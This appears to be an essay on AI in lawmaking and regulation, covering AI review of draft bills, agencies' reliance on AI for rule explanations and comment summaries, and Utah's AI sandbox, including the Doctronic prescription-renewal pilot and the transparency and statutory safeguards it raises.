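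AI is well suited to checking draft bills. It could probably have caught the outdated cross-reference in SB 574 before the deadline for amendments, and it could list every other statute that a new definition affects. Using AI this way does not change who makes the decisions.

AI drafting tools would do less to speed up lawmaking, at least in a case like SB 574, where writing the text was not the slow part. Lobbyists can use the same tools, so legislators may receive more bills and amendments than they can read.

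Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, observe that unelected officials in agencies increasingly rely on AI to generate, interpret and carry out policy, while the law on delegation, giving reasons and judicial review still rests on the assumption that humans do this work. A US agency must normally explain a new rule and answer significant public comments. If officials choose a rule and AI then writes a plausible explanation, a court may review reasons that no official had. If AI summarises 50,000 comments, the summary may omit the one that exposes a serious flaw. An agency could reduce this risk by publishing the summary before the comment period closes, so that people can object if it misrepresents what they said.

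### Who controls a rule that is easy to change?

In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for Doctronic's pilot to stop immediately, saying it had learned of the arrangement only after the system was live. The American College of Physicians also objected to letting AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Legislators had voted for the office and its powers, but not specifically for AI renewals of the 191 drugs.

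The state kept the pilot and formed a working group with the board. Nolla then became the first company to meet the board before receiving approval. The critics got part of what they wanted within months, which the rule's flexibility made easier. A later administration could use that flexibility to drop the meetings just as quickly.

Companies have more opportunities to influence such a rule than the public does. An applicant in Utah can propose its own safety benchmarks, and although the state must approve them, the applicant knows the product far better than the officials do. The office is also responsible for both protecting the public and fostering innovation. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists the statutes that the state has agreed not to enforce fully against these companies, including parts of its medical, pharmacy and telehealth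 laws. An official who has signed such an agreement may find it awkward to admit that the pilot was a mistake.

Publicity is the simplest protection against this. Utah publishes its agreements and gives the legislature a report every year. ALEC's *Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act*, a model law from an American group of conservative legislators and businesses, would instead exempt application reviews from open meetings laws to protect companies' confidential information. Companies have a fair claim to keep their source code private, but a much weaker claim to hide the error rate at which a state will stop checking their work.

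Legislators can also limit what is open to change. The statute should settle who pays for harm, who may see the results and when a person can insist on a human, because people need to rely on those rules for years. Regulators can then adjust sample sizes, test questions and lists of permitted tasks as the systems change. The strict version should return automatically if the evidence stops arriving. For example, if a company misses a monthly report, full human review could resume the next day.
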